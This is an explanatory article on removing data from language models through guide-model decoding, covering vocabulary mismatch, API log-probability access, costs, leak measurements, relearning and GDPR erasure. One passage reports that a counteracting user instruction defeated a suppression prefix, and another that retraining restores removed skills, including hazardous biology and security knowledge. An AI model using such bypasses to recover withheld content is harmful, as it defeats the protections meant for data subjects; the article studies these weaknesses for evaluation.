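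Matching tokens by their spelling solves only part of the problem, because models also divide text differently. One model might encode "Hogwarts" as a single token, while another splits it into "Hog" and "warts". When the first model assigns probabilities to whole words, the second has probabilities only for the next fragment. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that the two sets of probabilities can't be compared until they are mapped to a common space.

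Most experiments so far have avoided mismatched vocabularies by taking the guides from the target model's own family. A target with no small models in its family needs another solution.

### Matching tokens by their text

Merchant and Levy built a simple bridge between vocabularies. It looks up the text of each guide token in the target's vocabulary and, if there is no exact match, shortens the text until it finds one. The guides' contrast for that token then applies to every compatible target token. For example, the contrast for "abcd" applies to the target's "abcd", "abcde" and "abcdef". The bridge needs building only once for each pair of vocabularies and adds almost no computation afterwards.

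The bridge's weakness is that a short token can begin many words. If the exposed guide favours "Hog" as the start of "Hogwarts", the bridge also penalises "Hogan" in the target. The guides' scores would separate the two words only at their next token, after the target has already selected a word.

Merchant and Levy tried guides from three other families on TOFU, with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama target as before.

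| Guides | Overall, linear | Overall, ranks | Utility, linear | Utility, ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (same family) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

On this benchmark, the drop from the results with same-family guides is large, although the paper describes the two as close. The best score, 0.59, is below the 0.63 that plain gradient ascent got in the same comparison. The linear form also needed a λ of 2.4 to 3.0 instead of 1.5, perhaps because the bridge transfers only part of the useful contrast. Some of the loss could come from the guides' pretraining, which differed from the target's.

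### Predicting bytes instead

Computers store text as bytes, which have only 256 possible values. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. *ByteMark* (2026) surveyed the vocabularies of 35 public language models and found that every token corresponds to a specific sequence of bytes (an empty one for some special tokens). Bytes can therefore serve as a shared vocabulary, provided that token probabilities can be converted into byte probabilities.

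Language models predict the next token poorly when the text is cut off mid-word. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* gives the example of "Hello wor". OLMo2-1B gives "ld" a probability of only 0.0005, because "world" was always a single token in its training data. After "Hello" alone, it gives "world" a probability of 0.03.

The paper's method goes back to the last point where the division into tokens is certain and considers every token that fits the letters since then. Suppose the only tokens that fit "wor" are "world" at 0.03, "work" at 0.01 and "worry" at 0.01 (the last two numbers are invented). The next byte is then "l" with a probability of 0.6, and "k" or "r" with 0.2 each. Longer text can be divided in several ways, but the method ignores any division that the model's tokenizer would never produce, which leaves very few. The conversion loses almost nothing. OLMo2-1B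 needed 0.87 bits to predict each character of English text, compared with 0.85 when it worked in tokens.

Once all three models predict bytes, the guidance formula works as usual. This is how the small OLMo pair guided Llama-3.1-8B in the example from the first section.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Tuned OLMo2-1B | Guided Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (following instructions) | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
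| GSM8K | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The gains on GSM8K and MMLU were large, although Llama's own MMLU score was barely above guessing, probably because it received no worked examples. On AlpacaEval 2, the combination only matched the small guide. Still, the results show that a guide from another family can be very useful when the conversion is close to exact.

The main drawback of generating byte by byte is speed. An English token averages about 4.5 characters, so each one takes four or five steps. The method also works only with vocabularies built by byte-pair encoding, the most common technique.

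Converting directly between two token vocabularies would avoid the extra steps. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) gives an exact conversion between any two vocabularies built by byte-pair encoding. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) uses a simpler method. For each token the first model might produce, it finds the token that would begin the same text in the second vocabulary, then adds up the probabilities of tokens with the same match. Tokens whose text is too short to determine a match go into a leftover category. Both papers are about distillation, but the same methods could convert a guide's predictions to the target's vocabulary.

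Retraining can also give models a shared vocabulary. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) moved several models to one vocabulary to combine their predictions, and *Bolmo* (2025) turned existing models into byte-level ones through further training. For guidance, only the small guides would need retraining, to use the target's vocabulary.

### What the target has to reveal

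Guidance requires access to the target model's next-token probabilities, but not its weights. It also requires a way to make the target continue from whichever token the combined system chooses. Anyone running an open-weight model has both, but customers of the main commercial services mostly don't, and their access has shrunk.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash returned log-probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* (2026), a user on Google's developer forum asked why newer models didn't, and was told that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this was intended. Some customers had already built on the feature. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that it worked for two Gemini 3 models until the service began rejecting the request. Anthropic's interface accepts requests written for OpenAI's software,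 but its 2025 documentation lists the log-probabilities setting as ignored.

OpenAI's support for log-probabilities varies by model. Its interface can reject requests with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In March 2026, developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested newer models with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives for each token. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a log-probability for the chosen token but produced a server error when developers requested two or more alternatives, although one developer later got GPT-5.4 to accept a request for 20. OpenAI's developer guidance says users can switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If log-probabilities are still unavailable with reasoning on, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't return any.

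Providers have said little about their reasons, but one likely reason is to protect their models from being copied. *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries* (2026) describes distillation from logits as one of the most efficient ways to pass on a skill, and a competitor learns far more from a model's probabilities than from its text alone. A user in another forum thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, guesses that OpenAI also wanted to hide information about special tokens.

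Where a service does show the top few tokens, guidance can reweight those and ignore the rest, as in the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 experiments. This often makes little difference, because most methods discard improbable tokens anyway. For example, contrastive decoding with α = 0.1 considers only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the top one. If the top token has a probability above one third, at most 19 others can meet that threshold, since 20 would bring the total above 1. A list of 20 tokens, the most that such interfaces usually offer, then contains every candidate. But if every listed token is unwanted, guidance can't promote a better one from outside the list.

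A user who can't see the target's probabilities can still sample several complete answers and use the guides to rank them. This works only if the target sometimes gives a good answer without guidance. If it gives an unwanted answer 99% of the time, ten attempts will all be unwanted about 90% of the time.

### The extra computation

A model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Running a target with N parameters and two guides with n each therefore takes about 2(N + 2n) operations per token, compared with 2N for the target alone, an increase of 2n/N. Two 1-billion-parameter guides add about 3% to the computation for a 70-billion-parameter target and 25% for the 8-billion-parameter one that Merchant and Levy used on TOFU. In UCD's main experiments, two 7-billion-parameter guides added about 108% for a 13-billion-parameter target. If a target uses only some of its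 parameters on each token, N counts only those, so the guides add proportionally more computation.

Merchant and Levy checked the formula by timing more than 1,200 combinations of model sizes on two kinds of data-centre machine. Total GPU time was close to the prediction. The delay for the user was far smaller, usually under 0.1%, because the guides ran on separate processors at the same time as the target. The only added delay came from the machines exchanging logits, and it rose to between 0.2% and 0.5% for targets with fewer than 20 billion parameters and the largest vocabulary, about 262,000 tokens.

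Simpler arrangements are slower. The next table compares the formula with the extra time per token in three earlier experiments. The GPT-2 figures come from Liu and colleagues, who ran everything on one GPU. The Llama figures come from Mitchell and colleagues, and the Qwen2 figures from SecDecoding.

| Target and guides | Predicted increase | Increase in time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, two 124-million-parameter guides | 32% | 98% |
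| GPT-2 Large, two 774-million-parameter guides | 200% | 255% |
| Llama 2 70B, two 7-billion-parameter guides | 20% | 52% |
| Qwen2-72B, two 1.5-billion-parameter guides | 4% | 48% |

Small models are slower than their size suggests because their layers still run one after another. In Mitchell and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter model by itself generated 28 tokens per second, only three times the 70-billion-parameter model's 9.3. The formula is a fair guide to a large provider's costs, but it can badly underestimate the delay for someone running all three models in turn.

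Guidance can also reduce the memory needed for training while increasing the memory needed to run the models. For Llama 2 70B, Suriyakumar and colleagues needed two 48-gigabyte GPUs to train UCD's guides, while gradient ascent needed eight 141-gigabyte GPUs. To run the models, UCD needed four of the 141-gigabyte GPUs, while a model whose weights had been changed directly needed one.

### Drafting with a guide

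Speculative decoding can recover much of the lost time. In Mitchell and colleagues' version, the small tuned guide drafts several tokens. The large and small base models then each process the whole draft in a single pass, which gives the combined system's probabilities at every position. The system keeps the draft up to the first token that differs from its own choice, replaces that token and starts again. The output is the same as it would be without drafting.

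| Tokens drafted at a time | Chatbot requests, tokens per second | Reddit questions, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 13.2 |
| 8 | 13.8 | 15.1 |
| 16 | 12.1 | 14.2 |

The best setting was about 2.5 times as fast as guidance without drafting on the Reddit questions, and 2.3 times as fast on the chatbot requests. Drafting helps because the small tuned model and the combined system agree on most tokens. Longer drafts eventually waste more work, since the system discards everything after a disagreement. In unlearning, the clean guide would be the natural choice for drafting, because the combined system is meant to behave like a larger version of it.

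### When distillation is cheaper

Distilling the guidance into the target removes the running cost in exchange for some training, provided that the user has the target's weights. Merchant and Levy work out when this pays off. Running two guides costs 4n operations for every token. Training the student costs about 6N for each token of the forget set, and the guides in the teacher add 4n. Distillation becomes cheaper once the number of tokens the system has processed reaches

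passes through forget set × tokens in forget set × (3N / 2n + 1)

For a 7-billion-parameter target, two 1.3-billion-parameter guides and five training passes over a forget set of 0.8 million tokens, the break-even point is about 36 million tokens. A popular chatbot would reach that total very quickly, but a single back-test might never reach it. With a 70-billion-parameter target and 1-billion-parameter guides, the break-even point rises to about 424 million tokens, because the student takes more computation to train and the guides add relatively little.

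These figures are probably somewhat low because the formula leaves out the additional 2N per token needed to run the teacher's frozen copy of the target. If training runs that copy on every pass, the first break-even point rises to about 47 million tokens.

### Choosing λ

Trying different values of λ is easier than deciding which result is best, because it requires no retraining. A user can run the target and guides once over some test text, store the logits, and calculate the guided probabilities for any number of values. Only tests of generated text need a new run for each value.

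To choose a strength for reducing toxicity, the user needs prompts, a toxicity scorer and a measure of fluency. Liu and colleagues compared strengths from 1.0 to 2.2 on 1,000 prompts. They used 2 for toxicity but 3.2 for sentiment, so a good value for one task may not suit another. For transferred fine-tuning, λ = 1 is a reasonable default because it has a meaning in the theory, though tuning on a small set of questions with known answers can find a better value.

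Unlearning is harder because the right amount of forgetting depends on a retrained model that the user doesn't have. Utility on the retain set is little help in choosing λ. In Merchant and Levy's TOFU tests, it stayed flat over the range where the privacy score improved most.

Dine and Furon's rule sets an upper limit on λ without a retrained model. A user could instead choose λ with the privacy test from MUSE. A retrained model should assign forget-set passages about the same probability as similar passages it wasn't trained on, so the user could raise λ until the guided model does too. This requires comparable text from outside the training data, such as later articles from the same newspaper. On MUSE, it would also give a higher λ than the one that worked best for questions.

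### Several removal requests

A company that removes one author's books will soon hear from others. The formula allows for this, since Liu and colleagues point out that one could add or subtract any number of guides, though they didn't test it. With a separate pair for each request,

guided logits = target logits + sum over requests of λ × (clean guide's logits − exposed guide's logits)

The extra computation grows with every request. With 1-billion-parameter guides and a 70-billion-parameter target, 20 pairs would add 57% to the computation and 100 pairs would add 286%. If all the requests shared one clean guide, the increases would be 30% and 144%. However, the shared guide must not have been trained on any of the unwanted data, so a new request could require retraining it.

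The contrasts can also interfere with each other. If two forget sets contain the same fact, both pairs will suppress it, which has roughly the same effect as doubling λ and can remove far too much. Small errors also accumulate. Suppose each of 100 pairs shifts an unrelated token's logit by 0.1 in a random direction. The total shift will typically be about 1, enough to change the token's odds by a factor of nearly 3. If the shifts all went the same way, perhaps because the exposed guides had similar training, the total would be 10. Suriyakumar and colleagues list combining several removals as an open question.

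Training one pair on all the requests together seems safer. The extra computation at inference stays at 2n/N, overlapping facts count only once, and the guides are small enough to retrain regularly. Merchant and Levy tested successive requests and larger forget sets on MUSE, and included the first forget set in the score to check that later removals didn't undo earlier ones. Guidance and repeated distillation held up well, but so did most of the competing methods. All methods except gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set scored within the margin of error of one another.

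## Whether guided outputs amount to removal

At its best setting on TOFU, Divergence Decoding gave the target model almost the same scores as a retrained model without changing any of the target's weights. Whether that counts as removing the data depends on what the person asking for removal wants. Someone whose medical records ended up in a training set might want the system never to reveal them. They might also want the records gone from every part of the system. Or they might object to the company having used the records at all, and want things to be as if it never had.

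### What the weights and the guides still hold

Guidance can't remove knowledge from the target model, because the target behaves as it originally did when run without its guides. An employee could run it this way, and so could anyone who stole the weights. A software fault that disabled the guides would have the same effect. If the developer publishes the weights, guidance offers no protection, since anyone who downloads them can leave out the guides.

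The exposed guide, the one trained on the forget set, adds the risk of a leak. *UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a leaked model of this kind would contain exactly the data that the developer wanted to forget. One person's records are a tiny part of the target's enormous training set, whereas the exposed guide may have been trained for ten passes over a short collection of text that people specifically asked to have removed. The guide is also small enough to copy easily, since a model with a billion parameters takes up about two gigabytes.

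This risk varies by method. δ-Unlearning trains its guide to forget the data, so it doesn't need a model that has memorised the data. Trigram guides are probably riskier than neural ones, because a table of the three-word sequences in a short document is nearly a copy of the document.

Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that UCD could create accountability problems if anyone misrepresents it as permanent data deletion. They also leave open what unlearning should mean for a method that produces no new weights.

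### When only the outputs matter

Most people see only a commercial model's outputs. If a guided model gave every possible output the same probability as a retrained model would, no user could tell the two apart by asking questions, whatever the weights contained. Merchant and Levy argue that changing the weights is therefore unnecessary in many practical cases, and that it harms the model's usefulness more than guidance does. For example, a company could use guidance to respond quickly to a stream of separate copyright complaints, and an analyst running a back-test doesn't need to hide the data from anyone.

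Their claim about usefulness holds for most of the methods in their TOFU comparison. Linear guidance kept utility at 1.00, while gradient ascent with training on the retain set lowered it to 0.86 and SimNPO lowered it to 0.90. UNDIAL was the exception. It changes the weights but scored 1.07, slightly above the retrained model's 1.03. UNDIAL lowers the logit of each token in the unwanted text by a fixed amount, then trains the model to match the adjusted predictions. It did poorly on privacy, scoring 0.43, barely better than the 0.38 of the model before unlearning.

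Dong and colleagues' own experiments contradict the claim more directly. The researchers compared ways of making the smallest GPT-Neo model forget 15,000 passages that models in that family are known to have memorised. Extraction likelihood measures how much the model's continuations overlap with the memorised text, so lower is better. MAUVE and perplexity measure the quality of its ordinary writing.

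| Method | Extraction likelihood | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.202 | 0.72 | 17 |
| Contrastive decoding, weaker | 0.089 | 0.33 | 52 |
| UNDIAL, weaker | 0.111 | 0.67 | 33 |
| Contrastive decoding, stronger | 0.017 | 0.17 | 158 |
| UNDIAL, stronger | 0.019 | 0.45 | 66 |

For a similar amount of forgetting, contrastive decoding damaged the writing far more than UNDIAL did. But Dong and colleagues' approach subtracts a model that has memorised the forget set, with no clean guide to cancel out its general knowledge of language. DExperts had the same problem when it used only an anti-expert. The target model also had just 125 million parameters. The result is a good argument against guiding with a single memorising model, but we can infer little from it about UCD or Divergence Decoding, which use a pair.

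Guidance with two good guides seems to preserve more of a model's usefulness than most changes to its weights. The scores so far don't establish whether it keeps the model from revealing what it is meant to withhold, because they mostly come from one answer per question or from average probabilities, while a user can ask repeatedly.

### Asking the same question 128 times

Suppose a model reveals a secret in 1% of its answers. A test of one answer will usually miss it, but someone who asks 128 times has a 72% chance of seeing the secret at least once. Many benchmarks use greedy decoding, which hides the problem because it never shows what else the model might have produced.

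*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) scores each answer by how much it reveals and defines leak@k as the expected highest score among k answers. For TOFU, an answer scores 1 if a separate model judges that it implies the correct answer, and 0 otherwise, so leak@k is the chance that at least one of k answers scores 1.

To estimate it, they generated 200 answers to each question and calculated how often a random selection of k would include a leak:

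leak@k = 1 − (number of ways to choose k answers with no leak) / (number of ways to choose any k answers)

For example, if 2 of the 200 answers leak, a random 100 of them will include at least one leak about 75% of the time. This gives a steadier estimate than generating k answers once and taking the worst.

The next table gives their results, in percentages, for making Llama 3.2 1B forget 20 TOFU authors, with answers sampled from the model's full probabilities.

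| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 63.5 | 88.6 |
| Retrained | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on retain set | 26.1 | 57.0 | 83.5 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 20.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO (a later variant) | 10.9 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting, which is too harsh on some of them. The retrained model never saw the forgotten authors, yet by guessing it answers 62% of the questions about them correctly at least once in 128 attempts. Similarly, one question in their tests on MUSE was which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The retrained model had never seen the article, but it gave the correct answer, 669, in one of its 64 attempts.

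Negative preference optimisation leaks 4 percentage points more than the retrained model with one answer and 12 points more with 128, so repeated sampling exposes knowledge that a single answer hides. BLUR-NPO leaks less than the retrained model at every number of answers in the table, so on this measure it forgets too much. RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, samples answers from the model during training, adds the ones that leak to the forget set, and trains against those too. It leaks 4%, compared with 62% for the retrained model, a gap so large that it might reveal that someone had tried to remove the answers.

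In these experiments, leaks often depended on a single token. Once the model samples the first token of the forgotten answer, it assigns very high probability to the rest. Cutting off improbable tokens therefore greatly reduces leakage. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.2, leakage on TOFU stayed nearly flat however many answers were drawn, even at a temperature of 1. A provider can impose a limit like this on its own service, but the text will be less varied.

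Guided models may have an advantage here because the guides run at every step. If the target produces the first token of an unwanted answer, the guides can still steer it away from the next one, provided that the exposed guide can predict how the answer continues. Merchant and Levy ran their own leak@k test on TOFU and report that the distilled version of Divergence Decoding matched the retrained model. They describe both guided versions as "competitive". They take this as evidence that distillation makes more than a fragile, surface-level change.

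The result is good evidence that the distilled model doesn't output the knowledge, but it can't show that distillation removed anything from the weights. Leak@k measures what a system outputs under repeated questioning, so a system can pass whether it has lost the knowledge or is only suppressing it. The guided versions also did fairly well, even though the weights of the model being guided still contained all of the knowledge.

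### Distilling into old weights or new ones

Distillation is an improvement on guidance for anyone worried about leaks, because it produces a single model with no guides to disconnect and lets the developer delete the exposed guide afterwards.

*DUET* (2026) offers a rough comparison, though it uses a prompt instead of guides. A hidden prefix instructing a model to avoid the subject of Harry Potter lowered its score on questions about the books from 40.0 to 4.5. When users added an instruction that counteracted the prefix, the score rose back to 37.6. A model distilled from the prefixed one scored 6.0 normally and only 7.3 under the same attack. Guides should be harder to bypass than a prefix, because no user instruction can switch them off. But they are useful only where their predictions differ, and unusual wording or another language might leave little difference between them.

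The harder test is whether the knowledge comes back when someone trains the model further. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, studied this with an experiment that gives distillation every advantage. (The lead author is Bruce W. Lee, not the Lee of the MUSE benchmark.)

1. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. Korean was the skill to remove.
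2. They trained a second model on the English alone, which made it the ideal retrained model.
3. They trained the first model to imitate the second on both languages, until their predictions were almost identical.
4. They trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the second model in the same way.
5. They trained all three on Korean for up to 500 steps, at several learning rates, and recorded the fastest relearning.

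The model that had once known Korean relearned it much faster than the other two models learned it, although its outputs had matched those of a model that had never seen the language. The new model learned it about as slowly as the retrained one. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division from a model and left addition and subtraction.

This is a problem for the distilled version of Divergence Decoding, because its student starts as a copy of the target. Even if the guides were perfect and the student matched them exactly, traces of the forgotten data could remain in the weights and make relearning easy. Merchant and Levy's finding that the distillation gradients peak in the middle layers doesn't rule this out. They tested robustness with repeated questions, not further training.

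How much relearning matters depends on what the developer is removing. An attacker who retrains a model on someone's medical records must already have the records, so the model relearning them does little further harm. The danger is that training on part of the forget set, or on similar text, restores the rest. This is clearly possible for a skill like Korean, where training on some sentences helps with others. It is less clear for isolated facts, and Lee and colleagues tested only skills, namely Korean and arithmetic.

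Training a student from random weights avoids the problem, even if the teacher is imperfect. Lee and colleagues also used three standard unlearning methods to produce teachers, then distilled each one into a randomly initialized student. Every student resisted relearning better than its teacher did. The weakest result came from a poor teacher, which had only 62% accuracy on the arithmetic it was supposed to retain and still had 6.8% on the arithmetic it was supposed to lose. The best teacher scored 80% and 1.3%.

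Training a new student takes a great deal of computation, so they tried damaging the old weights instead of discarding them:

student's starting weights = (1 − c) × unlearned weights + c × s × random noise

The number c sets how much of the old model to destroy, and s sets the scale of the noise. Distillation then repairs the damage. As c approaches 1, the student becomes more resistant to relearning, but distillation takes longer. At the strongest setting, this method, called UNDO, produced a model as robust as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

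The results were more modest when Lee and colleagues used UNDO, with c at 0.25, to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security from a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. The model became more resistant to relearning, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, since the distillation used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

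Neither paper tests the seemingly obvious combination of using a guided system as the teacher for a student with new weights. This would cost 60% to 80% as much as retraining, which is still far too much for a single request. But developers often distil a large model into a smaller one anyway to reduce running costs, and using the guided version as the teacher would add only the cost of running two small guides. The choice of λ would still matter, because the student would learn any answer meant to be forgotten if the teacher still gave it a substantial probability.

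### What the law asks for

Article 17 of the GDPR (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016) gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data "without undue delay" on any of six grounds. These include withdrawing the consent the company relied on, if it has no other legal basis, and showing that it processed the data unlawfully. Another ground is that the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose.

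The right to erasure doesn't apply where the processing is necessary for freedom of expression, legal claims, or scientific research that erasure would seriously impair, among other purposes. Ireland's Data Protection Commission notes in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* that national law can narrow the right further. When a company has published the data and must tell others about the request, Article 17 lets it consider cost and available technology, but there is no such allowance for the duty to erase its own copy.

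Article 17 doesn't explain what erasure means for a neural network. A company might argue that a model's weights contain no personal data, only billions of numbers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is responsible for consistent application of the GDPR across Europe, addressed that argument in December 2024. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data from the training set may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so regulators have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. If it is, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation. To qualify, a model has to meet two conditions:

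- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant.

Both conditions cover any means that the company or another person is reasonably likely to use. Regulators should also consider direct access to the model and the chance that it reaches unauthorized people.

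Guidance can help meet the condition about queries, and a good leak@k result would be useful evidence that the condition is met. Guidance does nothing to prevent direct extraction, because the target's weights are unchanged. The test also includes means available to the company itself, which can run the target without its guides whenever it likes, so it would not be enough for the company to argue that outsiders have no reasonable way to reach unreleased weights. A guided model that had memorised someone's records would therefore be unlikely to count as anonymous.

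The GDPR would then still apply to the model. This wouldn't make the model illegal, but the company would need a legal basis for using the data and would still have to answer requests for erasure. The opinion is about anonymity and doesn't settle whether suppressing someone's data in the outputs would satisfy such a request. Regulators can choose how to respond when a company has broken the rules. The law firm A&O Shearman lists fines, temporary limits and erasure of the unlawfully processed data among the options in *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*.

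The exposed guide may be in a worse legal position than the target. The EDPB's examples of models that can't be anonymous include one fine-tuned on recordings of a person to mimic their voice. A small model fine-tuned to predict the records of a few named people looks much closer to that example than a general language model does.

No method can undo the original processing of the data, since the training has already happened. Retraining comes closest, if the company also deletes the old model and its copy of the data. Gradient ascent and distillation have to use the data again, but only for a while. UCD and Divergence Decoding need the guide model trained on the data for as long as the service runs. If a person asked a company to stop using their records, a company using either method would train a new model on those records and consult it every time it generated a word.
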